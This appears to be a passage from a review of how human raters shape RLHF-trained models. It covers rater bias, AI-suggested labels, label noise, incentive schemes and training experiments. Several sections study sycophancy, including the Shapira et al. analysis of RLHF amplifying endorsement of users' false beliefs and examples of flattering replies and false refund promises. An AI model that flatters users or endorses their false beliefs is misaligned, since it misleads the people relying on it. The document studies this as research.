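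People did better in an experiment reported in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers rewrote replies to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, people leaned slightly against the exaggerated versions. AI graders picked the flattering reply about 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about half the time for people.

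This doesn't overturn Hosking's result, because the tasks differ. A reader can see padding and flattery in the text, particularly when a reply praises "your insightful question", but has to check other sources to find out that a fact is wrong. Raters who choose the flattering reply half the time are also a weak defence against sycophancy, and they may choose subtler flattery more often. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) summarises several studies in which annotators favoured longer replies and replies that matched the user's beliefs. The longer replies in those ordinary pairs may also have contained more useful information, a problem that the rewritten pairs avoid. This work doesn't settle whether warmth without flattery sways raters.

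Hosking and colleagues also found that checking for specific errors changes a rater's overall score. Workers who had just gone through the list of errors gave overall scores that matched those errors more closely than did the scores of workers who rated only overall quality. Asking "Does this reply keep to the policy?" before "Which reply is better?" might therefore lead raters to give more weight to a false promise.

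### When an AI proposes the answer

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara hired 410 crowd workers to label quotations from community discussions, mainly about vaccines and health in New York. Five workers labeled each quotation, choosing from 20 themes. Some worked unaided. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as a line of text or already highlighted on the screen.

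Majorities of workers chose 40 percent of the themes GPT-4 would have suggested when they saw no suggestions, and 81 to 87 percent when they saw them. The number of quotations given the theme "Basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. Telling workers that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. Workers who saw suggestions felt more confident in their answers but took longer, partly because they also answered a question about how useful the suggestions were.

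Neither of the usual quality checks would have shown a problem. Workers failed check items about as often with suggestions as without, and agreement between workers went up. GPT-4's score for matching the human labels (F1, which runs from 0 to 1) also rose, from 0.47 to 0.79, when those labels came from people who had seen its suggestions. A company that tested its agent this way would partly be measuring how persuasive the agent is.

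The themes had no agreed right answers, so Schroeder and colleagues can't say whether the suggestions made the labels worse. In the 2025 experiment by Beck's team, which did have right answers, 2,784 participants checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and put errors into some of them.

How often people followed a wrong suggestion depended on the kind of mistake. They caught 82 percent of misprinted numbers and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that broke the definitions printed at the bottom of every screen. A refund on day 45 is this last kind of error, since nothing looks wrong until the rater applies the rule. People also rejected good suggestions, and only 21 percent accepted a correct figure for one table that needed specialist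 knowledge.

Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked the AI's as wrong. They rejected fewer figures than the others did, so they let more errors through but wrongly rejected fewer correct ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The trade-off would be less even in a queue where raters must rewrite every reply they reject. If false promises are rare but expensive, a shop would rather have a few unnecessary rewrites than a rater who approves a bad reply to avoid typing.

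Participants who had said a week earlier that they distrusted AI caught more errors. That attitude wasn't randomly assigned, so something else about them may explain the difference. The researchers did randomly assign some participants to start with three wrong suggestions, but this didn't make them more careful later.

Everyone in this experiment saw a suggestion, so it doesn't show how accurate they would have been without one. Schroeder's team had an unaided group but no correct answers to score against. An experiment with both would show how much a wrong suggestion lowers accuracy. It should also vary the deadline, since *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology estimates made with AI advice, found that people relied more on the advice under time pressure.

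### Crowd workers who use AI unasked

Workers can also use AI that the researchers did not provide. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers to summarise research abstracts. From keystrokes and a classifier that recognises machine-written text, they estimated that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that around 30 percent did so when given no instructions about AI. Asking workers not to use a language model, or making it harder by disabling copy and paste, cut use by about half.

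The AI-assisted summaries were good but resembled each other. When the researchers asked workers not to use AI, the summaries contained fewer essential keywords. A client who checks only quality may therefore reward workers who use AI despite being asked not to.

These figures date from 2023 and concern writing, which is the easiest part of a rater's job to hand to a chatbot. They apply better to a project like Lily, where raters write explanations, than to a queue where raters only click on a reply. Accusations are also more likely to be right when more people use AI. If 30 percent of the 10,000 contractors in the earlier example used it, instead of 5 percent, equally accurate reviewers would correctly identify 2,400 people and wrongly suspect 350.

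### Short experiments and long jobs

Randomized experiments have shown that AI suggestions, question layout and the tone of a reply can change labels. Pay and the risk of rejection also change them when extra effort can improve the work. All of this evidence comes from short jobs. Tasks took about nine minutes on average in Ho's experiments and 35 minutes in Schroeder's, and even the lawyers averaged less than five hours each. By comparison, someone working the median hours in the union survey would work about 1,500 hours in a year.

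Long-term exhaustion has therefore hardly been tested. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), an overview of annotation methods, says that long sessions without breaks tire annotators and make their answers more variable, but this describes fatigue within a session rather than exhaustion over a year. None of these experiments varied unpaid waiting, the fear of losing a contract or repeated exposure to distressing conversations.

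A data company could test some of this in its own queues. It could randomly assign new raters to shorter or longer shifts, then have them all rate the same conversations, including some with known policy breaches, in the first week and again after six months. It would also have to record who had left, because the most exhausted raters might be gone before the second test.

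## Theory: when rater errors cancel and when training amplifies them

The experiments on raters measure errors only in the labels. With mathematical models, researchers can trace an error further, through the reward model and RLHF, and work out under what assumptions it shrinks or grows. Most of these assumptions have not yet been tested on working raters.

### Random error weakens a preference

Suppose careful raters would choose the honest refund reply over the false promise with probability p, and that slips of attention flip a share e of the labels at random. A choice of the honest reply survives with probability 1 − e, and a choice of the promise turns into its opposite with probability e. The share of labels that favour the honest reply is then

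(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = (1 − 2e)p + e

If p is 80 percent and e is 20 percent, the result is 68 percent. The honest reply's lead over an even split shrinks from 30 points to 18, but most labels still favor it, as they will whenever e is below one half. At exactly one half, the labels contain no information. Above that, most labels favor the other reply, which would require raters to mislabel deliberately.

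The formula also covers raters who sometimes label without reading. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who judges carefully with some probability and otherwise flips a coin. Half of the coin flips match the careful answer, so a rater who flips a coin for 40 percent of the labels does the same damage as one who reverses 20 percent of them.

More labels can make up for this. With 20 percent flipped, a nearly even comparison needs about 2.8 times as many labels to reach the same certainty. Developers can also correct for the error if they know its rate, e. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a version of DPO that subtracts the expected effect of flipped labels and divides by 1 − 2e. The same arithmetic turns 68 percent back into 80. But a wrong estimate of e can distort the result. If the true error rate is 10 percent, the labels show 74 percent,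 and a developer who assumes 20 percent will overcorrect to 90.

Reward models tolerate a good deal of random error in practice. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained them on data with a growing share of random labels. The average score on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model picks the better reply, was 80.4 percent with a quarter of the labels random, 72.2 percent with three quarters random, and 53.2 percent, close to chance, with all of them random. Systematic error can also be harmless. A uniform shift in how raters used the rating scale hardly mattered, because a bias has to favour one kind of reply over another to affect what the model learns.

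Careless raters often err in the same direction, because a rater who skips the policy tends to pick the friendlier reply, even when it makes a false promise. Suppose raters choose the honest reply 80 percent of the time when they check the policy and 30 percent of the time when they don't. Once more than 60 percent of them skip the check, most labels will favor the false promise, and collecting more labels only makes the reward model more likely to prefer it.

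### The rater-state hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this reasoning to a rater's state, meaning their mood, attention and self-control at the time of the judgment. They are concerned that long-lasting strain, for instance from reading about abuse and suicide all day, might bias many raters' judgments in the same direction. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have no direct evidence that it has happened to any model. Most of what they cite about strain comes from content moderators, whose job is different.

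In their model, each state s has its own set of scores, and the Bradley-Terry rule turns these into a probability for that state. The reward model never sees the state, so it fits the average:

average P(A preferred to B) = the mean, over all states s, of sigmoid(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

In an invented example, a user describes a business plan with a serious flaw. Rested raters prefer a candid reply to a soothing one 60 percent of the time, and tired raters 35 percent of the time. If 40 percent of the labels come from tired raters, the average is 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 35 = 50 percent. The last two columns give the share of candid replies after training at two settings of β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

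| Labels from tired raters | Labels for the candid reply | Candid reply's score lead | Trained model, β = 1 | Trained model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |
| 40% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 45% | −0.20 | 45% | 12% |

With β at 1, the trained model reproduces the raters' split. With β at 0.1, training raises the odds to the tenth power, so odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 58 to 1. At this lower β, a change of 15 percentage points in the labels moves the model from nearly always candid to mostly soothing.

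The example assumes that the model can give only these two replies and starts out equally likely to give either. It also assumes that the reward model fits the averages exactly, that training reaches the optimum, and that no other signal rewards candour. Real training meets none of these conditions fully, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size. The gap between rested and tired raters is also made up. The audits of label data gave mixed results on fatigue, and a tired rater might just as well prefer the shorter reply.

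Checking agreement between raters would not reveal the problem. In this example, two rested raters agree 52 percent of the time and two tired raters agree 54.5 percent of the time, so a reviewer comparing the shifts would, if anything, trust the tired shift more.

Raters who share an employer and a schedule are likely to be tired at the same time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the effect with a standard formula from survey statistics. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels carry only about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation doesn't change the expected average, but it makes the actual average less certain. For a true preference of 60 percent, the typical sampling error grows from about 1.5 points to 7, enough that one bad month at one supplier could change which reply gets the majority.

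With more than two replies, the reward model no longer fits every average exactly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that it instead ranks replies by Borda count, which is each reply's average chance of beating the others. Suppose 60 percent of raters rank a candid reply first, a soothing one second and an evasive one last, while the other 40 percent rank soothing first, evasive second and candid last. The candid reply beats each rival 60 percent of the time. The soothing reply beats the candid one 40 percent of the time and the evasive one every time, for an average of 70 percent. The reward model therefore scores the soothing reply highest, even though a majority of raters prefer the candid reply to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) extends the point to any hidden difference between raters, including different guidelines.

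### Predictions about strained raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained raters to favour replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotion and put off practical advice. They derive five predictions:

- The longer raters have worked with disturbing material, the more they prefer unconditional validation.
- Models trained on such labels show this style most on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and least on neutral questions.
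- Models whose raters worked under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts.
- On prompts about distress, the affected models validate much more than they redirect.
- On borderline safety prompts, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, they lean towards supportive conversation and away from stock refusals.

Training for general warmth, the paper argues, would make a model warmer on every kind of prompt. That explanation is rather easy to rule out. Intentional design, which the paper also lists as a rival explanation, is harder to rule out, because a company that deliberately taught its model to comfort distressed users and stay businesslike elsewhere would produce much the same pattern. Only the first prediction concerns the raters, and testing it requires records that data companies keep private.

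The proposed audit gives each model 200 prompts, 50 in each of four categories, and collects at least five replies to each prompt. Software then measures features of the replies, such as how early the first validating sentence appears. The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tülu 3, an openly released model. Because GPT-4o judged the new reply pairs for Tülu 3's preference training, the pilot cannot test how strain affects human raters. It can show whether the measurements work, and perhaps whether a style passes from one model to another.

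### When training amplifies sycophancy

A better-developed theory concerns raters who favour agreement with the user. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief. They sort the possible replies into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it, then ask when RLHF makes endorsement more common.

With light training, sycophancy rises if, among the replies the starting model would write, the endorsing ones score higher on average than the correcting ones. With heavier training, it rises if the endorsing replies have the higher average of exp(r / β), the factor by which training multiplies each reply's probability. This is equivalent to endorsement having a positive covariance with that factor. The two conditions can give different results because the exponential gives great weight to a few very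 high scores.

Suppose a model endorses the false belief half the time. Nine in ten of its endorsing replies score 0, and the tenth, a charming one, scores 3. All of its correcting replies score 0.5. The correcting replies have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.3, so light training, with β at 5, lowers endorsement to 49.5 percent. Stronger training, with β at 1, makes the charming reply much more common and raises endorsement to 64 percent, which a developer could not have predicted from testing only the lightly trained model.

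The change in endorsement also depends on the starting model. It is proportional to the share of the model's replies that endorse a false belief multiplied by the share that correct it, so a model that almost never endorses false beliefs changes very little.

Shapira and colleagues trace the score difference to the raters. It can come only from comparisons between an endorsing and a correcting reply, and it depends on the average log-odds that raters pick the endorsing one. This average can be negative even when raters pick the endorsing reply more often. Suppose they pick it 55 percent of the time in nine of ten pairs and 10 percent of the time in the tenth. They then favour endorsement in most pairs and in 50.5 percent of all choices, but the average log-odds are slightly negative because the strong rejection in the tenth pair outweighs the slight preference in the other nine. The result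 assumes that the Bradley-Terry rule describes the raters' choices.

The researchers tested how often public reward models favour endorsing replies over correcting ones. For each test question, they generated 64 replies of each kind and scored them with the reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where endorsing replies had scored higher on average and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

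This is good evidence for the link between reward scores and model behaviour, but weaker evidence about raters, because the researchers measured reward models rather than the people whose labels trained them. Correction also had the higher average score on most questions, so the theory gives no reason to expect that RLHF always makes a model more sycophantic.

Schulman asked whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models will be more sycophantic when the same person does both. Separate raters would be less likely to share the user's mistake, though they might still side with the user out of politeness.

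They propose subtracting a fixed amount from the score of every endorsing reply, just enough to keep endorsement at its starting level. In the example with β at 1, subtracting 0.57 points would return endorsement to 50 percent. Developers would need a reliable detector of endorsement, because training against a faulty one would reward replies that flatter in ways it misses. The correction also doesn't reduce any sycophancy the model had before this training.

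### What a rater gains by checking

Pay and supervision help decide which kind of error a queue produces. A simple model treats the rater as someone who weighs costs. The rater makes the effort to check a case if

chance of being caught × loss if caught > cost of the effort

Suppose opening the shop's policy and order history takes a rater five minutes, worth $1.25 at $15 an hour. A reviewer looks at one label in 20, and a rater who skips the check gets half of the refund cases wrong. Skipping the check then carries a 2.5 percent chance of being caught, so checking pays only if getting caught would lose the rater more than $50. Withholding the $1.25 for a bad label is far too small a penalty, but losing a week's work, worth $435 at the union survey's median wage and hours, is more than enough. This fits the proofreaders who found fewer typos once they knew their pay was safe. The model leaves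 out conscience, which clearly motivated the rater who pictured a cancer patient reading her edits.

The size of the penalty doesn't determine what the rater must get right to avoid it. Suppose a rater earns a $1 bonus for each match with the reviewer and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the reviewer will choose the promise. Choosing the promise then earns the rater 70 cents on average, while choosing the honest reply, which the rater believes is better, earns 30. If the whole team makes the same prediction, their labels will be biased in the same direction, and raising the bonus will make the bias worse.

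Some raters may care more about how the model behaves than about their pay. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues that raters can steer an RLHF-trained model by misreporting their preferences. For example, a rater who would prefer candid replies 60 percent of the time can choose them every time, which pulls the average further toward candid replies. The paper adds that this advantage disappears in the extreme case where every rater already picks a favourite with certainty, because they have no strength of preference left to exaggerate. Designers can make honesty the best strategy in other cases too, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that doing so makes the trained model somewhat worse.

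### Proposals to pay for accuracy

Having experts check more labels would help tell careful raters from careless ones, but Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that this would often take 100 to 500 checked labels, because in many datasets people are nearly evenly split on most pairs. For a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week, the company might as well pay the experts to do the rating.

They propose paying raters for giving the same answer to repeated items, much as the platforms in the Latin American fieldwork penalised changed answers. This requires no expert or known correct answer, and it doesn't penalise raters for unusual opinions they hold consistently. But the method depends heavily on the assumption that careless raters answer at random. A rater who always picked the longer or friendlier reply without reading it would be consistent and earn the full reward.

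The team also compares two ways of paying raters. A bonus for passing a threshold tempts them to do just enough to pass, while pay that rises steadily with the score gives them no such stopping point. In the model, both come closer to the ideal contract as the company checks more items, but steady pay does so faster. With four times as many checks, the shortfall drops to about a quarter of its original size under steady pay and only to about 44 percent under the bonus.

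Check items would catch the rater who always picks the longer reply, as long as the longer reply is sometimes clearly worse. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that good check items have an unmistakable answer and look like all the others. They pick candidates from the pairs that an existing reward model scores with the most confidence. In a trial with 90 paid annotators, passing these items separated accurate from inaccurate workers better than passing items that openly told people which option to select. The researchers suggest that the disguised items influenced how people worked, but the result may only mean that careful people do well on both the check items and the rest. Choosing items this way also tests raters on pairs the model already scores with confidence and leaves the debatable cases unchecked.

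AI suggestions undermine all these schemes, as Yin, Su and Li (2026) show in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If the AI is nearly always right, a rater who accepts everything is nearly always right too, so checking hardly raises the rater's pay. Suppose checking an answer takes effort worth ten cents to the rater and catches every mistake. If the AI errs once in ten cases, the bonus per correct answer must be at least $1 to make checking worthwhile. If it errs once in 1,000, the bonus must be at least $100. Yin, Su and Li prove that every payment rule based only on accuracy has this problem, although better-designed rules may slow the rise in cost.

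Their solution is for the company to replace a small share of the AI's suggestions with planted errors and pay a bonus only for correcting those. If 5 percent of suggestions are planted errors, a bonus just above $2 makes the ten-cent check worthwhile. The bonuses cost the company about ten cents per label, however good the AI becomes.

Yin and colleagues report budget savings of about 70 and 80 percent on two datasets, but they simulated the raters, who behaved exactly as the equations require. They also assume that all raters are alike and that the company knows how effort translates into accuracy. Real raters would learn what planted errors look like. Participants in the emissions experiment caught most misprints and missed most violations of the definitions, so a company that planted misprints would be paying people to look for mistakes they already catch. The researchers suggest reusing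 the AI's own past mistakes, which are harder to recognise, but someone has to find them first.

None of this helps when a question has no known answer. Peer prediction rewards an answer for helping to predict other people's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) adapts this older idea to judging language models. Peer prediction can draw out honest opinions if those opinions reflect something real that all the raters have noticed. But if the raters can't see the shop's policy and all make the same mistake, it would reward their wrong answers too.

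### Three accounts of what a label is for

So far, "error" has meant a departure from a correct answer, but it is still open who decides which answer is correct. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three ways to understand a rater's label. It may extend the designers' own judgment to cases they have no time to judge themselves. It may be evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or it may carry authority, because the people asked have a right to a say in how the system behaves.

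| Account | What makes a label wrong | Suitable check | Coyne's example of a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | The designers would have answered differently | The designers' own labels | Should the model sound excited or neutral? |
| Evidence about a fact | The facts are otherwise | Expertise, agreement between raters | Is this medication dose correct? |
| Evidence about a community's views | It misstates what the community thinks | A representative sample | Is it offensive to repeat a song's offensive words? |
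| Authority | Someone else's judgment has replaced that of the people asked | Fair selection and independence | Should the model take a stance on a political controversy? |

The refund case fits the extension account, except that the shop's policy takes the place of the designers' judgment. Day 45 is outside the 30-day limit even if a representative sample of the public would approve the refund.

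The business plan case is less clear-cut because it depends on what the designers want. The tired raters' shift towards soothing replies is an error if the aim is candour, but if the aim is comfort, the rested raters are the ones making mistakes. A tired rater's answer may even be better evidence of what a discouraged user would like to hear. On the authority account, tired raters' judgments still count, just as tired voters' ballots do, but an employer who exhausted raters on purpose would be manipulating the result.

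Ordinary quality control can therefore do harm. Removing raters who disagree with the designers makes sense if labels are meant to extend the designers' judgment, but it ruins labels meant as evidence of community views, and it takes away the independence raters need if they are meant to have authority. Coyne reads the InstructGPT paper as treating labels mostly as extension, since OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and Anthropic's 2022 paper as treating them mostly as evidence. Instructions often don't specify which role raters have. A rater told only to prefer "helpful, truthful, and harmless" replies could follow company policy, public opinion or private conviction. If raters choose different standards, their disagreements will look like random error even when each rater is careful and consistent.

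Coyne recommends separate procedures for separate questions, with experts answering questions about doses and a representative group handling political controversies. The authority account fits the existing workforce least well. Coyne grants that a lone annotator has no authority, and that a group gains it only if it is representative and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. Contractors whom a data company recruits, scores and can dismiss within two weeks are far from meeting these conditions.

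Whether it is useful for a rater to report what the reviewer expects also depends on the account. Such a label is worthless as evidence or as an exercise of authority, but it is exactly what the designers want if labels are meant to extend their judgment and the reviewer accurately represents it.

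## Training experiments: what models learn from raters' judgments

Researchers can test the theory by training copies of one model on labels that differ in a known way, then comparing what the copies write. They can do this without access to a laboratory's annotation queue, but it takes many training runs, so nearly all of these experiments use small models and public data.

### How much random error costs

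Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured the effect of random labelling errors. They trained a model with 770 million weights for two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as an assistant. A reward model with 11 billion weights supplied the "correct" labels, and the researchers made between 5 and 50 percent of them wrong. After training the small model on these labels with DPO, they measured its win rate, which is how often the reward model scored its new output above its old output. A win rate of 50 percent would mean that training had not improved the output.

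When less than 30 percent of the labels were wrong, raising the error rate by ten points lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little at 45 percent and did harm at 50 percent.

The damage from flipped labels may speed up because the number of labels needed grows faster and faster as the error rate rises. To judge a nearly even comparison with the same certainty, a developer needs about 6 times as many labels at 30 percent error as with no error, 25 times as many at 40 percent, and 100 times as many at 45 percent. A dataset of fixed size can therefore be large enough at low error rates but quickly become too small as the rate rises.

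Some real datasets may be near that point. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 percent of the labels in HH-RLHF, the collection Anthropic published in 2022, are wrong. That is close to the 37 percent of cases in which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their crowd workers. Many of these "errors" probably concern two replies of similar quality, but they may still do as much harm as other errors. At the same overall error rate, Gao's team found no clear difference in harm between errors spread evenly over all pairs and errors concentrated on close pairs.

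Developers can also change the training method to limit the damage from noisy labels, though the gains are modest. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), standard DPO scored 877 on one measure without added noise, 729 at a noise level of 0.3 and 400 at 0.6. A version designed to withstand noise scored 924, 713 and 447 at the same levels. In a task about health workers' priorities, models trained on noisy labels with standard DPO tended to interpret ambiguous terms in unusual ways, while those trained with the robust version interpreted them more narrowly.

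The damage can be hard to see in the usual tests. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), a model became slightly better at telling preferred replies from rejected ones as the researchers added noise, but the replies it wrote won fewer comparisons. RewardBench also tests only how well a model chooses between replies. Reward models held up well on it with a quarter of their labels random, but a good score doesn't guarantee that an agent trained with the reward model will write well.

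All these experiments concern errors that favour no particular kind of reply. *PLC-DPO* (2026) still uses this design, swapping the chosen and rejected replies in up to 30 percent of pairs, with the same probability for every pair. The results therefore don't show that systematic bias is harmless, such as the bias introduced by raters who skip the refund policy.

Deliberately bad labels can resemble either kind. If a few raters sometimes picked the worse reply across a whole queue, the effect would be much like a small rise in random error, so the contractor who reported doing this was probably right to expect little harm. The same number of bad labels could do far more damage if they all concerned one narrow subject, because they might outnumber the honest labels there while the model's average quality hardly changed.

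### Training on different groups' ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested whether differences between raters carry over to models trained on their ratings. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate the replies that a model without safety filtering gave to prompts about gender. Participants rated toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities on a five-point scale. The researchers then trained copies of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' replies.

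| Ratings used in training | Comparison group | Quality measured | Difference after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's | Men's | Toxicity | 3.5 points lower |
| Liberals' | Conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 4.9 points higher |
| White raters' | Black raters' | Emotional awareness | 4.6 points higher |

The differences appeared only in the quality that the ratings described. Training on women's toxicity ratings, for example, didn't change emotional awareness.

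Black and conservative raters had given the original replies higher marks for emotional awareness than White and liberal raters had, so these results don't show that they want less of it. A rater who already finds most replies emotionally aware provides fewer examples of what to avoid, which may be why the model trained on those ratings improved less by GPT-4o-mini's standard. The experiment shows that a group's way of rating can affect a model, but not that the model then suits that group better. Testing that would require members of both groups in each comparison to judge both models.

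The group differences were also small compared with the effect of training itself. Training on all the toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points, about seven times the gap between women's and men's ratings. The way the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a bigger difference than the raters' gender did:

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 points |
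| Average them | 22.9 points |
| Take the majority vote | 15.8 points |
| Use one rater's answer | 14.6 points |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 3.9 points |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. Part of the effect may come from the amount of data. Raters disagreed in about 85 percent of cases, so the unanimity rule discarded most of the data, while keeping every rating left about three times as many as keeping one per reply. But averaging, which also leaves one rating per reply, did nearly as well as keeping them all. An average preserves some of the strength of people's opinions, which a majority vote loses. A data company could therefore change a model more by switching from averages to majority votes than by recruiting a different group of raters, without anyone thinking of the switch as a decision about values.

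### Replies that share the same values

Raters can pass on a value only if the replies they compare differ in that value. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied this in four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At many points during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

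Supervised fine-tuning came first and changed the answers quickly. Fine-tuning one Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, raised its probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 points. Nearly all of that change came in the first tenth of the fine-tuning. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, raised its probability of a supportive answer by 15 points and hardly raised its probability of a neutral one.

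The researchers then trained the models on preference labels from HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from AI. They report "minimal to no value drift" at this stage. That fits their results for abortion after training on UltraFeedback, where no stance moved by more than 13 points. But on climate change, two of the three training methods raised support by 20 and 27 points, more than Alpaca had raised support on immigration. Preference training on ordinary data moved values less consistently than fine-tuning did, but sometimes still moved them considerably.

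Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small changes to the training pairs, because most chosen and rejected replies took similar positions and differed in length, tone or style. To test this, they had a model write one supportive and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts, and marked the supportive one as better. DPO then raised support on immigration by 53 points. SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO, raised it by 15 points, and PPO, a reinforcement learning method that developers often use for RLHF, left it unchanged. PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented a shift, and weakening the penalty allowed more change.

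Ali's team also found that the effect of ratings depends on the training method. With the same ratings of toxicity and emotional awareness, DPO lowered toxicity by 15.9 points, while GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, lowered it by 2.0.

Whoever selects the replies for an annotation queue limits what its raters can teach. If a shop's policy rules out a refund and both replies refuse it, the rater can influence only how the agent refuses. If one reply falsely promises the refund, the rater's choice affects the agent's honesty. A company could hire raters with strong views about honesty and still see no effect if they never had to choose between an honest reply and a dishonest one.

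The WildChat result also complicates the contrast between fine-tuning and preference labels. The neutral answers in that dataset came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. When developers fine-tune a model on another model's replies, it can pick up habits that raters rewarded in the other model. Those habits would look like an effect of fine-tuning, although raters may have helped create them.

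### What the model already had from pretraining

Before a model learns from raters' judgments, it is pretrained to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. A reward model usually starts from a pretrained model, so some of its preferences may come from pretraining rather than from raters' labels.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Across ten public reward models, those based on Llama favoured words about achievement more, while those based on Gemma favoured words about relationships more.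 The researchers found the same contrast in the underlying models before preference training.

The team then trained its own reward models from Llama and Gemma, with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped shrinking. About 100,000 pairs were enough to remove most of it, but reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both. Another research group's Llama and Gemma reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, perhaps because that group's training method preserved more of what the original models had learned.

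Scores for single words are a narrow measure of values, and a preference for "freedom" may have little effect on how a support agent handles a refund. But the labels were identical, so the raters can't have caused the difference.

To isolate the raters' influence, researchers must instead keep the starting model fixed and change the labels, as Ali's team did. Outsiders can also see when a habit appears, because some developers publish a copy of their model after each stage of training. *The One-Word Census* (2026) put 96 short questions to such copies of OLMo, an openly released model, and compared the answers with those of 105 other models. OLMo gave the most common answer 23 percent of the time before fine-tuning and 54 percent afterwards, although part of that increase came from learning to answer questions at all.

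| What researchers change | What they keep the same | What a difference can show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group of raters | Starting model and rated replies | Whether it matters who rates | Ali and colleagues |
| The contrast between replies | Starting model and training method | How far labels can move a value | Bhatia and colleagues |
| The starting model | Preference labels | What pretraining contributed | Christian and colleagues |
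| The stage of training | The model's earlier history | When a habit appeared | *The One-Word Census* |

Comparing training stages can also give evidence against pretraining as the cause of a habit. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tracked the stock denials that chatbots give about themselves. These denials did not become more common over four trillion words and word fragments of OLMo's pretraining, although the text was recent enough to contain many examples of them from chatbots. But a habit that appears during later training on preference data may not come from human raters. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that the preference data for one version of OLMo 3 includes pairs judged by a GPT model.

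### Did African raters teach ChatGPT to say "delve"?

The best-known claim about raters' tastes is that ChatGPT picked up the word "delve" from them. A Guardian column suggested this because the word is more common in African varieties of English, such as Nigerian English. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that "delves" rose from 0.2 uses per million words in biomedical abstracts in 2020 to 14.4 in early 2024.

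Juzek and Ward looked for "delve" and other words that ChatGPT overuses in collections of English from different countries, and did not find them especially common in any country's English. This is weaker evidence against the claim than it seems, because most of the collections contain about a million words each and "delve" is rare. At its 2020 frequency in biomedical abstracts, it would appear about once every two million words, so a collection of this size could easily fail to show a fivefold difference between countries.

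They also asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the overused words. When "delve" was in the first sentence, participants chose the version without such words about 58 percent of the time. Many of them may have already learned to associate the word with AI, so their choices are weak evidence of what raters preferred before ChatGPT came out.

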